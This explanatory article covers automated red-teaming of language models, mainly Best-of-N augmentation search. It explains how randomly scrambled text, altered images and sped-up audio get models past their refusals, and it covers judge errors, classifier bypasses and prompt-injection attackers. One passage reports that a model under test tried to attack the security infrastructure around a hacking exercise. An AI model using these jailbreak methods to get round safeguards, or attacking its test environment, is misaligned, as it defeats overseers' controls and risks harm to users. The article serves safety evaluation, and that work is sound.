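# Red-teaming frontier models with automated augmentation search: what it can and cannot establish about safety

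## What red-teaming tests and what people conclude from it

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find out how it fails. Attacks on a large language model usually consist of ordinary input. A tester asks for something the developer does not want the model to provide, such as working malware, and keeps changing how they ask until the model complies or the tester gives up. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, also include updating the model to avoid the harmful outputs found.

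One automated red-teaming method sends a single harmful request many times with random surface changes, such as scrambled spelling, a different typeface in an image or a faster voice in a recording. These changes are called augmentations, provided the meaning of the request stays recognisable. An augmentation search samples many of them until the system complies or the budget of attempts, money or hours runs out. Best-of-N jailbreaking is the usual example. The search produces a number that people use to draw conclusions about safety. How much they can conclude depends on what exactly the tester attacked and who decided that an answer was harmful.

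### How a model comes to refuse

The first stage of training teaches a model to continue text, and a model fresh from that stage will continue a request for malware much as it would a request for a recipe. Later training teaches it to refuse. Ganguli and colleagues described an early version of this procedure in detail. Their testers chatted with a model through an interface that offered two possible replies at each turn, and they picked the more harmful one. The researchers used those choices to train a second model, called a preference model, which gives low scores to replies that people would probably find harmful. They then used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to push the chatbot towards replies with high scores. Nobody wrote a rule about malware, and the researchers let the testers decide what counted as harmful.

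The training produces a learned tendency, but does not guarantee that it holds for wording unlike that in the training data. Newer recipes therefore include training against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes jailbreak tests in which half the prompts came from an attacker that was not used to produce training data, to check whether the robustness carried over.

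Companies also add safeguards outside the model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls these system-level defences, as opposed to model-level defences such as refusal training. Companies rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the model's inputs and outputs and block exchanges that look harmful. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its first generation of such classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4% on a model that already had refusal training. But a classifier cautious enough to catch most harmful requests will also block some innocent ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately widened this safety margin for its Fable 5 model and expected the extra refusals to frustrate users. Anthropic also lists access controls and offline monitoring as layers of defence.

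A deployed product is therefore a target system, consisting of the model and the safeguards around it as the tester encountered them. Anthropic, for example, releases one model under two names. Claude Fable goes to the general public with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and Claude Mythos goes to approved organisations with looser ones. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". An attack that fails on Fable may work on Mythos, and each result applies to the model with those safeguards, not to the model alone.

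Some tests target the bare model and others the product with its safeguards. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests on Astra without the production safeguards, and noted that the results cover only one layer of the defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states which of the two configurations was used in each evaluation. Readers who miss such a note can easily take a score for the bare model as a score for the product, or the other way round.

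### Jailbreaks, judges and success rates

A jailbreak is an input that gets a target system to give help that its safeguards are meant to block. Many jailbreaks are narrow and unlock only one specific behaviour. A universal jailbreak is one prompting strategy that works, with little change, across many harmful requests. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one does not need a new strategy for each question. Testers decide how many requests count as "many". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on a later generation of Anthropic's classifiers, required an attack to draw out answers to all eight target questions, in detail comparable to what an undefended model would give. Red-teamers found no such attack in more than 1,700 hours of testing.

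Suppose a tester writes ten harmful requests and sends each of them once. The system refuses seven and answers three. The attack success rate, or ASR, is three in ten, or 30%. Mazeika and colleagues write the same idea formally. For a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack method produces test inputs $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, the target $f$ responds to each, and

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c(f(x_i), y)$$

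where $c$ is 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the tester now tries each of the ten requests five times, with a different augmentation each time, and six of the ten yield a harmful answer at least once. The ASR@5 is then 60%, where ASR@N means the share of requests that succeed at least once within N tries. But the tester has made fifty attempts, and if only nine of them worked, the success rate per attempt is 18%. Researchers report both kinds of rate, so the first thing to check in any published figure is whether the denominator counts requests or attempts.

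The $c$ in the formula stands for the judge, the person or model that decides whether a response counts as harmful. If one of the three answers in the single-try example was an obvious joke, a judge that counts everything except a refusal as harmful will report 30%, and a judge that counts only usable help will report 20%.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured this effect on real outputs. They gave the same 1,040 responses, from two models under one attack, to eight judges of the kind researchers commonly use. The judges agreed unanimously on 928 responses, nearly all of them clear failures of the attack, and split on the other 112. Because successes were rare, this disagreement was enough to make the reported success rate range from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. The 112 also included 39 of the 48 responses that a human annotator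 marked as successes.

Human judges also disagree about whether an attack succeeded. When Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate a sample of attacks a second time, agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when they reduced the five-point ratings to a yes or no. Such disagreements also occur outside research papers. In June 2026, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots and said that Fable 5 had given useful information on explosives, chemistry and other sensitive subjects. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak, because a real one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help.

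### From war games to automated attackers

The name "red-teaming" comes from military exercises in which one group of officers plays the enemy (red, in Cold War games) and looks for weaknesses in their own side's plan. Companies adopted the idea for computer security, paying people to break into their networks before criminals do. The practice took its present shape for language models around 2022. Ganguli and colleagues, at Anthropic, recruited 324 crowdworkers, told them to make an AI assistant behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks.

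That dataset was large for its time but had gaps. About 50 of the workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some, who were paid by the task, reused a template for requesting insults and changed only the words. The researchers saw no attacks that asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. Their informal testing also found a class of role-play attacks that the dataset lacked. They described manual red-teaming as expensive, and possibly slow, at scale.

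Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had tried an alternative a few months earlier in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They had one model write questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to judge the replies. Half a million generated questions drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%, without anyone writing a question by hand. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, its success rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions now contained the word "invisible" (as in what the chatbot would do if it were invisible). Automation produced many questions, but keeping them varied took separate effort because the training had concentrated the questions on one weakness.

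Perez and colleagues presented the method as a complement to human testers. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) still present it that way in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, and they give another reason to use it: safety training can raise scores on a fixed set of test prompts to the maximum, after which testers learn little from it, whereas an automated attacker can adapt to the model it is testing.

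As automated methods multiplied, researchers evaluated them in different ways. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, and showed that the maximum length of the target's reply, a setting that had been neglected, could change the ASR by up to 30%. To make results comparable, they built HarmBench, which has a standard way of scoring answers and a shared set of 510 harmful behaviours (400 in text and 110 involving images), ranging from cybercrime to misinformation. In the first round, they ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences, and found no attack that worked on every target and no defence that stopped every attack.

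### Three questions inside the word "safe"

Someone who calls a model safe may mean that it cannot do a harmful task, that its safeguards stop users from getting it to do the task, or that it does not act harmfully on its own, with no user attacking it. The last claim concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend.

Evidence about a model's capability, safeguards and conduct can support different conclusions about its safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which appeared two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, could be cited to call the model dangerous, fairly well guarded or well behaved. On capability, Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and became the first OpenAI model to reach the level of cyber capability that the company calls Critical. On safeguards, it refused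 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests. To examine the model's own conduct, the researchers gave it very hard hacking exercises and left a shortcut open, which was to attack the security infrastructure around the exercise. Astra never tried the shortcut, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried it in 56% of the tests.

Red-teaming with harmful requests, including augmentation search, tests a model's safeguards. It provides evidence about capability only if someone checks whether the answers would work, because a model too weak to write functioning malware may still be very easy to jailbreak into trying. These tests also always involve an attacker, so they don't address misalignment, which concerns what a model does without one.

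### Five conclusions

In June 2026, Anthropic took a leading model off the market for more than two weeks because of one jailbreak report. It had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the US government put both under export controls after learning of the report, in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

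Anthropic did not deny that the technique produced those outputs. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, it objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product, and that thousands of hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak. It later added that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. By the time the government lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

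The dispute was largely about what follows from a test result. People draw at least five different conclusions from red-teaming:

1. A failure exists. The target system gave a harmful answer at least once, so it can.
2. The failure would occur at a given rate with more attempts. A tester measures the ASR at, say, a hundred tries per request and states what an attacker with ten thousand could expect.
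3. No failure exists, because the test found none. Researchers call such an outcome a null result. Perez and colleagues worded the inference narrowly: if no test case draws out harm, there is evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases". Anthropic likewise said that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The qualification is easy to drop in retelling.
4. One model is more robust than another. OpenAI set Astra's 91.5% refusal rate beside 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
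5. The model is safe to deploy. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", a judgement that rests on red-teaming along with capability tests, monitoring and a decision about how much risk is acceptable.

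## How augmentation search works and what it found

The best-known augmentation search is Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) introduced. They came across it while testing models that take spoken input, after simpler attacks had mostly failed.

A program randomly alters a request and sends it to the model, and a judge reads the response. If the judge calls the response harmful, the program records a success and moves on to the next request. Otherwise it tries a new random alteration of the same request, up to N times. It doesn't use failed attempts to choose later alterations.

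Each attempt combines several alterations. For text, the program changes letter case and spelling. For images, it draws the request as words in a picture and varies the lettering and background. For speech, it varies speed, pitch, and background sound.

### How the researchers counted successes

Hughes and colleagues ran the loop on 159 requests from HarmBench, leaving out the benchmark's copyright items and those that come with supporting context. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per request for text, and 7,200 for images and audio. GPT-4o judged the responses using HarmBench's grading instructions, and they used extra rules to discard responses that were very short or merely restated the request. People then read every response the judge had flagged.

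Two of these choices affect the measured success rates in opposite directions. The reviewers counted a response as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete, and a stricter standard would have produced lower rates. But the search stopped as soon as a response was flagged as a success, so if a reviewer later rejected the flag, the request was recorded as unbroken even though it had attempts left. The researchers think this explains why the success curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 flatten at high N, and they warn against reading the flat part as a real limit.

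The researchers calculated the figures for smaller budgets, such as 100 attempts, from the same runs instead of running new ones. They shuffled each request's record of failures and success 100 times and averaged the results. If the first success for a request came at attempt 1,000, about one shuffle in ten would put it among the first 100. The paper's ASR@100 figures are therefore averages over many possible orders of attempts, and a single real run could come out higher or lower.

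### Results on the models of 2024

When the researchers sent each of 159 requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, unaltered, one (0.6%) drew a harmful answer. With 100 altered attempts per request, the attack success rate (ASR) was 41%, and with 10,000 it was 78%. GPT-4o's ASR was 89% with 10,000 attempts. The table gives the text results for six models and the cost of each run, including the judge.

| Model | ASR@100 | Cost | ASR@10,000 | Cost |
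|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | $3 | 95% | $321 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $9 | 89% | $866 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | $13 | 92% | $1,311 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | $14 | 78% | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | $22 | 64% | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | $34 | 50% | $3,428 |

Most of the successes were cheap. On the Claude and GPT models, more than half of the requests that succeeded within 10,000 attempts had done so within 100, at a hundredth of the cost of running all 10,000. For the least expensive targets, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash, the judge accounted for about 95% of the cost. The researchers tested the Gemini models with an optional safety filter switched off, reasoning that an attacker would do the same.

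Image attacks had a lower attack success rate (ASR) than text attacks on the same model. The ASR for images ranged from 25% on Gemini Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus, with GPT-4o at 56%. On the four audio models, it ranged from 59% to 87%.

The researchers also tested two targets with stronger defences. The search reached a 52% success rate on a version of Llama 3 trained with circuit breaking, a method meant to interrupt harmful output as it forms. The standard search reached only 5% on Cygnet, a commercial system from GraySwan that combines circuit breaking with undisclosed protections. In the paper's first version, the abstract doesn't mention the 5% result, and the introduction gives 67%, which the researchers reached only after adding instructions tailored to the model. About 90% of the Cygnet responses that the judge marked as harmful contained the defence's own interruption notice, because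 the defence cut in after the model had begun to comply. In the version published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) report similar success against o1, an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

All of these models date from 2024. Their developers have since replaced them, often with systems that have classifiers around the model, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the same search would achieve on current products.

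Other researchers have found a similar effect. A month before Hughes and colleagues, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, giving each of 450 harmful requests 25 random alterations. On models with safety training, success rose by up to 11 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B complied within 25 attempts that each changed a single character. These gains are smaller than those Hughes and colleagues reported, but the study used fewer attempts per request and a stricter count. A request counted as broken only if the share of flagged responses passed a threshold, which the researchers set using human ratings so that a stray error by the judge would not count. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, reproduced the original text search on three small open-weight (downloadable) models without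 added defences. A hundred attempts broke 89%, 92% and 62% of the requests.

### Why repetition works

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 1% of the time. A tester who asks once will almost certainly see a refusal. A tester who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer, and one who asks 500 times has a 99% chance. In general, if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

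$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

The term $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that every attempt fails, and it shrinks exponentially as $N$ grows. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found this exponential pattern for individual requests in the data from the Best-of-N experiments. But $p$ varies enormously between requests, so the average success rate across all requests climbs much more slowly than the rate for a single request, and it follows the power-law curves that researchers use for forecasting.

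So a small $p$ is enough, provided that it isn't zero and each attempt is a new random draw. Some of the randomness comes from the model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same output every time.

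Commercial services often give varying answers to the same prompt, even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to changes in server load, which change how many requests the server processes together (quoted in Willison, 2025). Hughes and colleagues considered the effect on their own results small.

The rest of the randomness comes from the alterations, and the researchers ran two comparisons to see how much each source contributed. In the first, they sent the unaltered text of each request 500 times at temperature 1, so only the model's own randomness could vary the answers. Resampling alone produced some harmful answers, but 500 altered attempts reached attack success rates of about 23% on Gemini Pro, 57% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66% on GPT-4o, which were 3.5 to 22 times the rates from resampling alone. With images, resampling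 produced no harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The second comparison set the temperature to 0. Without alterations, 500 repetitions barely raised the ASR on any text model except Gemini Pro. With alterations, the search still worked. Its ASR on text was 0.7 points lower than at temperature 1 for Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points lower for Gemini Pro, the largest drop. The ASR fell more on audio models. For text and images, changing the input therefore supplied most of the useful variation, and the model's randomness added to it.

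It is tempting to conclude that variation is powerful in itself, and the paper's explanation leans that way: the alterations spread the model's responses over a wider range of possibilities. The arithmetic suggests a slightly different way to put it. Write $p(a)$ for the chance that a request succeeds under a particular alteration $a$. The program draws a new alteration for each attempt, so the chance of success per attempt is the average of $p(a)$ over all the alterations it might draw,

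$$\bar{p} = \mathbb{E}_a[\,p(a)\,]$$

and the chance of success within $N$ attempts is $1-(1-\bar{p})^N$. Only the average appears in this formula. Altering a request therefore beats repeating it only when $\bar{p}$ is higher than the chance for the unaltered request. Temperature 0 is the clearest case. The unaltered request either works or fails, nearly always fails, and will go on failing however often the tester repeats it. If one alteration in 200 happens to get through, $\bar{p}$ is 0.5%, and 1,000 attempts will almost certainly find one.

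Refusal training presumably includes few requests with scrambled letters. That would explain why some alterations get through and why $\bar{p}$ is higher on altered text, but the experiments don't test this explanation directly.

### Successful prompts seldom work twice

Hughes and colleagues resent each successful input, unchanged, 100 times. At temperature 1, the inputs produced a harmful answer on average only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio. For text, the rate ranged from about 15% on Gemini Pro to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At temperature 0, most inputs either worked consistently or failed consistently.

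These rates probably overstate how reliably the alterations work. An alteration with a high $p(a)$ is more likely to succeed and end the search, so the researchers were retesting a favourable selection. The averages also hide a skewed distribution. In a more detailed test on Gemini Flash, the median successful recording worked again only about 2% of the time, but a minority of dependable ones raised the average to 15%.

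The successes didn't carry over to other requests either. The researchers applied 480 random combinations of audio alterations to every request on two Gemini models, and no combination broke more than 4% of the requests. When they searched by hand for a combination that would work widely, the best broke 5% on one model and 8% on the other. Speeding up a successful recording by just 10% before applying the same alterations made it about ten times less reliable. They also found no significant link between the subject of a request and the alterations that worked on it. When they showed models a list of text prompts that had succeeded and a list that had failed, the models could not describe a difference between them.

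Augmentation search thus finds inputs that happened to work, rather than universal jailbreaks. Most worked on only one request, and some worked only once. A developer would gain little by training a filter to recognise those exact inputs, because the next run would find different ones.

The difficulty of the requests is much more stable across models. The researchers ranked the requests by how many attempts each one took, then compared the rankings between models on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlations were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, nearly as high as the 0.78 and 0.86 between runs on a single model, GPT-4o mini, with different random seeds. The exception was the model with circuit breaking, whose rankings correlated with those of other models at 0.3 to 0.5. This may mean that circuit breaking protects against different requests than ordinary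 refusal training does.

The number of attempts was far less predictable than the order. For a single request, it often varied by a factor of ten or more between runs and models, so a figure such as "340 attempts" is one draw from a very wide distribution. Because some requests are hard for nearly every model, an ASR also depends heavily on the mix of requests. If more of the 159 requests had been hard, every percentage in the table above would have been lower.

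### Other automated searches and the information they use

Random sampling is one of several ways to automate the search for jailbreaks. The most useful way to distinguish these methods is by how much information they take from the target. A taxonomy from the US standards agency, NIST (2025), sorts attacks partly by what the attacker knows, and a NIST presentation by Vassilev names three levels of knowledge: white-box, grey-box and black-box.

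Gradient-based search needs the most access to the model. The search program reads the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) to calculate how a small change to the input would shift the probability of a compliant answer, then uses the result to choose the next change. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) calls such attacks open-box. People outside the company can't run them directly on a model available only through an online service, although text found by attacking an open model sometimes works on other model families. Some related methods work without the weights but need the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens, which not every service reveals.

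Attacker models need only the text of the target's replies, which any user can see, but they make much more use of it than random sampling does. The attacker model sends a request and, if the target refuses, rewrites the request based on the refusal. Genetic algorithms also use feedback, generating new prompts from the ones that came closest to success. Padmakumar and colleagues distinguish these methods, which start afresh on each target, from training a dedicated attacker, which is rewarded for each success and can apply what it has learned to the next target.

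OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a recent example of a trained attacker. OpenAI trained the attacker, GPT‑Red, against a group of defending models that were learning to resist it at the same time. It specialises in prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. GPT‑Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of one set of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

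Autonomous agents change the method of attack as well as the wording. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) have an agent write and revise whole attack programs instead of single prompts. *Learning to Coordinate* (2026) describes other systems that store what worked in earlier cases, or that run their attack programs and repair them where they fail. These agents draw on the target's replies, the results of running their own code and a memory of past attempts.

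Attacker models and agents both adapt to what the target does, so they resemble a determined human attacker more closely than random sampling does. In random sampling, the eleventh attempt is chosen the same way even if the tenth nearly succeeded.

### What a tester gains from random sampling

In return, the tester gets a test that is cheap and easy to run. Nobody has to train an attacker or think of clever prompts, and making 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost $9. An outside evaluator can run it through the same interface as any customer, without the company's cooperation, though the company may notice, since thousands of garbled requests for malware are easy to spot for anyone monitoring the account.

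Augmentation search is also more repeatable than human testing. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes manual red-teaming as hard to reproduce and difficult to extend to new model versions. A second team of human experts will have different ideas and skills, and nobody can tell how much of any difference in results is due to the team. Repeating an augmentation search will turn up different successful prompts, but the success rate should be about the same as long as the target system and the judge don't change.

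That rate has a definite meaning because the tester knows the sampling distribution. Vega and colleagues formally define a set of possible alterations and the probability of drawing each one. A batch of attempts is then a random sample from a known population, so ordinary statistics apply. If 20 of 1,000 attempts on a request succeed, the estimated rate is 2%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points either way. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) can therefore treat each attempt as an independent draw of attack, response and verdict, and estimate success for more attempts than they ran. When an attacker model rewrites its prompts, each attempt depends on the earlier ones, so there is no single rate per attempt to estimate.

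A tester who wants such a rate has to keep the loop running after the first success. Best-of-N stops there, which saves money but leaves at most one success per request for calculating the rate.

The attempts must also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that part of their own experiment had sent an identical prompt 100 times to a model running at temperature 0, which was close to making one attempt and copying it 100 times. Every stored response was genuine, so nobody could spot the fault by reading them. The researchers now recommend counting how many of the responses to each request are distinct. A low count suggests a fault but doesn't prove one, because a filter that blocks every attempt with the same stock refusal also produces identical responses.

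## What a successful attack shows

When an augmentation search stops on a harmful answer, people may conclude that the system is dangerous. That conclusion relies on five premises:

1. The output was harmful.
2. Someone could obtain it again.
3. The system tested is the one people can use.
4. A real attacker could spend the same budget.
5. The output adds something to what the attacker could already do.

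If all five are true, the system gives attackers help they can afford and could not easily get elsewhere. If one is false, a weaker conclusion usually still holds.

### What counts as a harmful answer

A model can comply with a harmful request without giving a useful answer. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4, and it printed the beginning of what looked like instructions for a bomb. When Souly, Lu and colleagues reran the attack for *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), the answers were mostly empty or incoherent and had no usable information about explosives.

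They reasoned that a model gives useful help only if it is both willing and able to. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests and an automated judge that scores each answer as

$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with nothing in it. The researchers compared several judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.48 too high on average, while StrongREJECT's was 0.01 too high. But an answer can be specific, convincing and wrong, as Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*.

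Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the judge model. Their comparison of eight judges on identical answers showed that this choice matters.

Some of the judges disagreed about what counts as harmful. Asked for fake news, one model wrote an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged for violence and two others treated as parody. Other disagreements came from plain errors, as when OpenAI's moderation tool, which is given only the answer and not the request, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. With one judge that rated harm from 1 to 5, it was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

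In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, human labellers rated answers on a scale where 1 is outright refusal, 3 is partial compliance and 5 is full compliance. Such a scale allows for answers between a yes and a no, but it may measure compliance instead of harm. Labellers could rate malicious code as harmful even if it would not run. The scale also doesn't measure severity, since a 5 for an insulting poem is less worrying than a 3 for a pathogen.

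Wan and colleagues labelled answers by hand, using a standard that depended on the severity of the request. For serious requests, such as weapons or hacking, an answer counted as a success if it gave steps towards the goal, even steps that would not fully work. For less serious ones, such as fake news, the answer had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes did not count. The rule is sensible, but a "success" in the weapons category doesn't establish that the instructions work. One person assigned all the labels, and could check code more easily than claims about an unfamiliar country.

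If the output was not harmful, the attack shows only that the model didn't refuse. The developer may want to fix that, but the attacker has gained nothing.

### Small judging errors add up

Augmentation search makes judging harder because it gives the judge so many chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of $N$ harmless responses is

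$$1-(1-f)^N$$

The formula that explains why repeated attacks work also applies to false positives, with the judge's error rate in place of the attacker's success rate. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 and the system never gives a harmful answer. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that the judge has wrongly flagged at least one response to a given request is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. After 10,000 attempts, it is over 99.99%, so the search would report an ASR of nearly 100%.

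An error rate of 0.1% is optimistic. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the eight judges each wrongly flagged between 6 and 45 of the 992 responses that the human annotator marked as failures, or roughly 0.6% to 4.5%. The table applies the formula to those rates.

| Judge's error rate on harmless responses | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
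| 0.6% | 45% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |
| 4.5% | 99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The independence assumption makes these figures too high for many real searches, because a judge tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of answer. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 10% of the responses to one request in a hundred, and none of the responses to the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.1%, but after 1,000 attempts at each request it will have falsely flagged one request in a hundred instead of 63. To correct an ASR, the tester therefore needs to know how the errors are spread across requests as well as their average rate.

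More attempts don't solve the problem. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes a similar point about software. If a program generates solutions until one passes an imperfect test, more sampling cannot lower the test's false-positive probability.

False positives are the biggest problem when the system being tested is very robust. If a system gives one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts, a judge that catches every harmful answer and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise about eleven flags, only one of them real. With the same judge, about 99% of the flags would be real for a weak system that gives harmful answers 10% of the time.

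Nguyen and colleagues found that the measured success rate depended heavily on the judge. They sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2, a small open-weight model, 100 times each. The share of requests that succeeded at least once was 100% with a judge that looked for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. After reading the answers themselves, the researchers informally estimated the share at about 42%. The crudest judge therefore more than doubled the apparent rate, but a large share of the requests had still drawn harmful answers.

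*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a harsher result for Best-of-N. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They collected 6,642 human labels for the outputs of several attacks and found that four commonly used judges did little better than chance on a balanced sample. The title somewhat overstates this finding, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged. Those responses are harder to classify than the ordinary refusals that make up most of a search's output.

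The correction also does not apply to the original Best-of-N figures, because Hughes and colleagues had people read every flagged response. Some of the false alarms they found were specific to this kind of search. In these cases, the model tried to decode the scrambled request, and the judge misclassified the decoded request as an answer.

This kind of review is practical because people only have to read the flagged responses. At an error rate of 0.1%, a search of 10,000 attempts produces about ten false alarms per request. Adding more automated judges is a poor substitute for human review, since the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. That helps if at least some of the flags are correct, but not if the judge made the same mistake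 each time. Reviewers who read only flagged responses will also not find the harmful ones that the judge missed.

### Repeating the attack on the real product

Once a person has confirmed that an answer is harmful, the tester should check whether it can be obtained again. Resending the same prompt often fails, as the Best-of-N retests showed, so the tester should also repeat the whole search. One success gives a very loose estimate of how often the attack works. If the first success comes at attempt 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate per attempt runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 270. Nguyen and colleagues note more generally that a successful example demonstrates a vulnerability but doesn't establish how consistently the attack works or how much effort it takes.

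Whether an attack can be repeated matters more for some harms than for others. Someone who wants a set of instructions can save the answer the first time, but someone who wants the model to write thousands of scam messages or carry out a long cyberattack needs it to keep complying. Even if the tester can't obtain the answer again, they can conclude that the system failed once under the recorded conditions.

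The conditions of a test may differ from those that customers face. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic tested whether 28 jailbreaks could get harmful biology questions past the classifier that guards the company's products. Most almost never did. A tester who attacked the model without the classifier could have reported successes that no customer could reproduce. Such a success still shows that one layer of the defence failed, so safety depends on the remaining layers.

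Classifiers don't always hold. The same study included Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that finds text to place before a request so that the classifier lets the request through. The attack evaded the classifier in 92% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A failure of the bare model can therefore still be harmful even when the product has a classifier.

The fourth premise concerns the attacker's budget. Attempts can be cheap, but the attacker also has to keep an account open. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left proprietary models out of its tests partly because submitting harmful queries for judging often got accounts suspended. Suspension isn't a concern for a tester who has the developer's permission, or for an attacker who has downloaded an open-weight model and needs no account.

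The attacker also needs a way to judge the outputs. A simple program can discard the refusals from 10,000 attempts, but someone still has to distinguish working instructions from plausible nonsense. An expert might do this in minutes, while a novice, who would benefit most from the help, may be unable to do it at all. Even if the attack exceeds the budget of the attackers being considered, others with more money, more expertise or a local copy of the model could still exploit the vulnerability.

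### Are jailbroken answers worse?

An attack that overcomes a model's refusal may still produce a poor answer. Souly and colleagues found early evidence of this when they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training. Since Dolphin would answer anyway, any drop in its scores had to come from the jailbreak. The jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse.

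Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this loss in *The Jailbreak Tax*. It is hard to grade bomb instructions, so they made models refuse questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbroke them. In one version they reworded sums to sound dangerous, asking for the total of one bomb and one bomb. The tax is the share of the model's normal accuracy that the jailbreak destroys:

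$$\text{tax} = \frac{\text{normal accuracy} - \text{accuracy when jailbroken}}{\text{normal accuracy}}$$

Jailbroken accuracy covered only the questions the model answered, so refusals didn't count as mistakes. Attacks that use another model to rewrite the request reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. The best attacks reduced it little or not at all, even though both kinds got past refusals about equally often.

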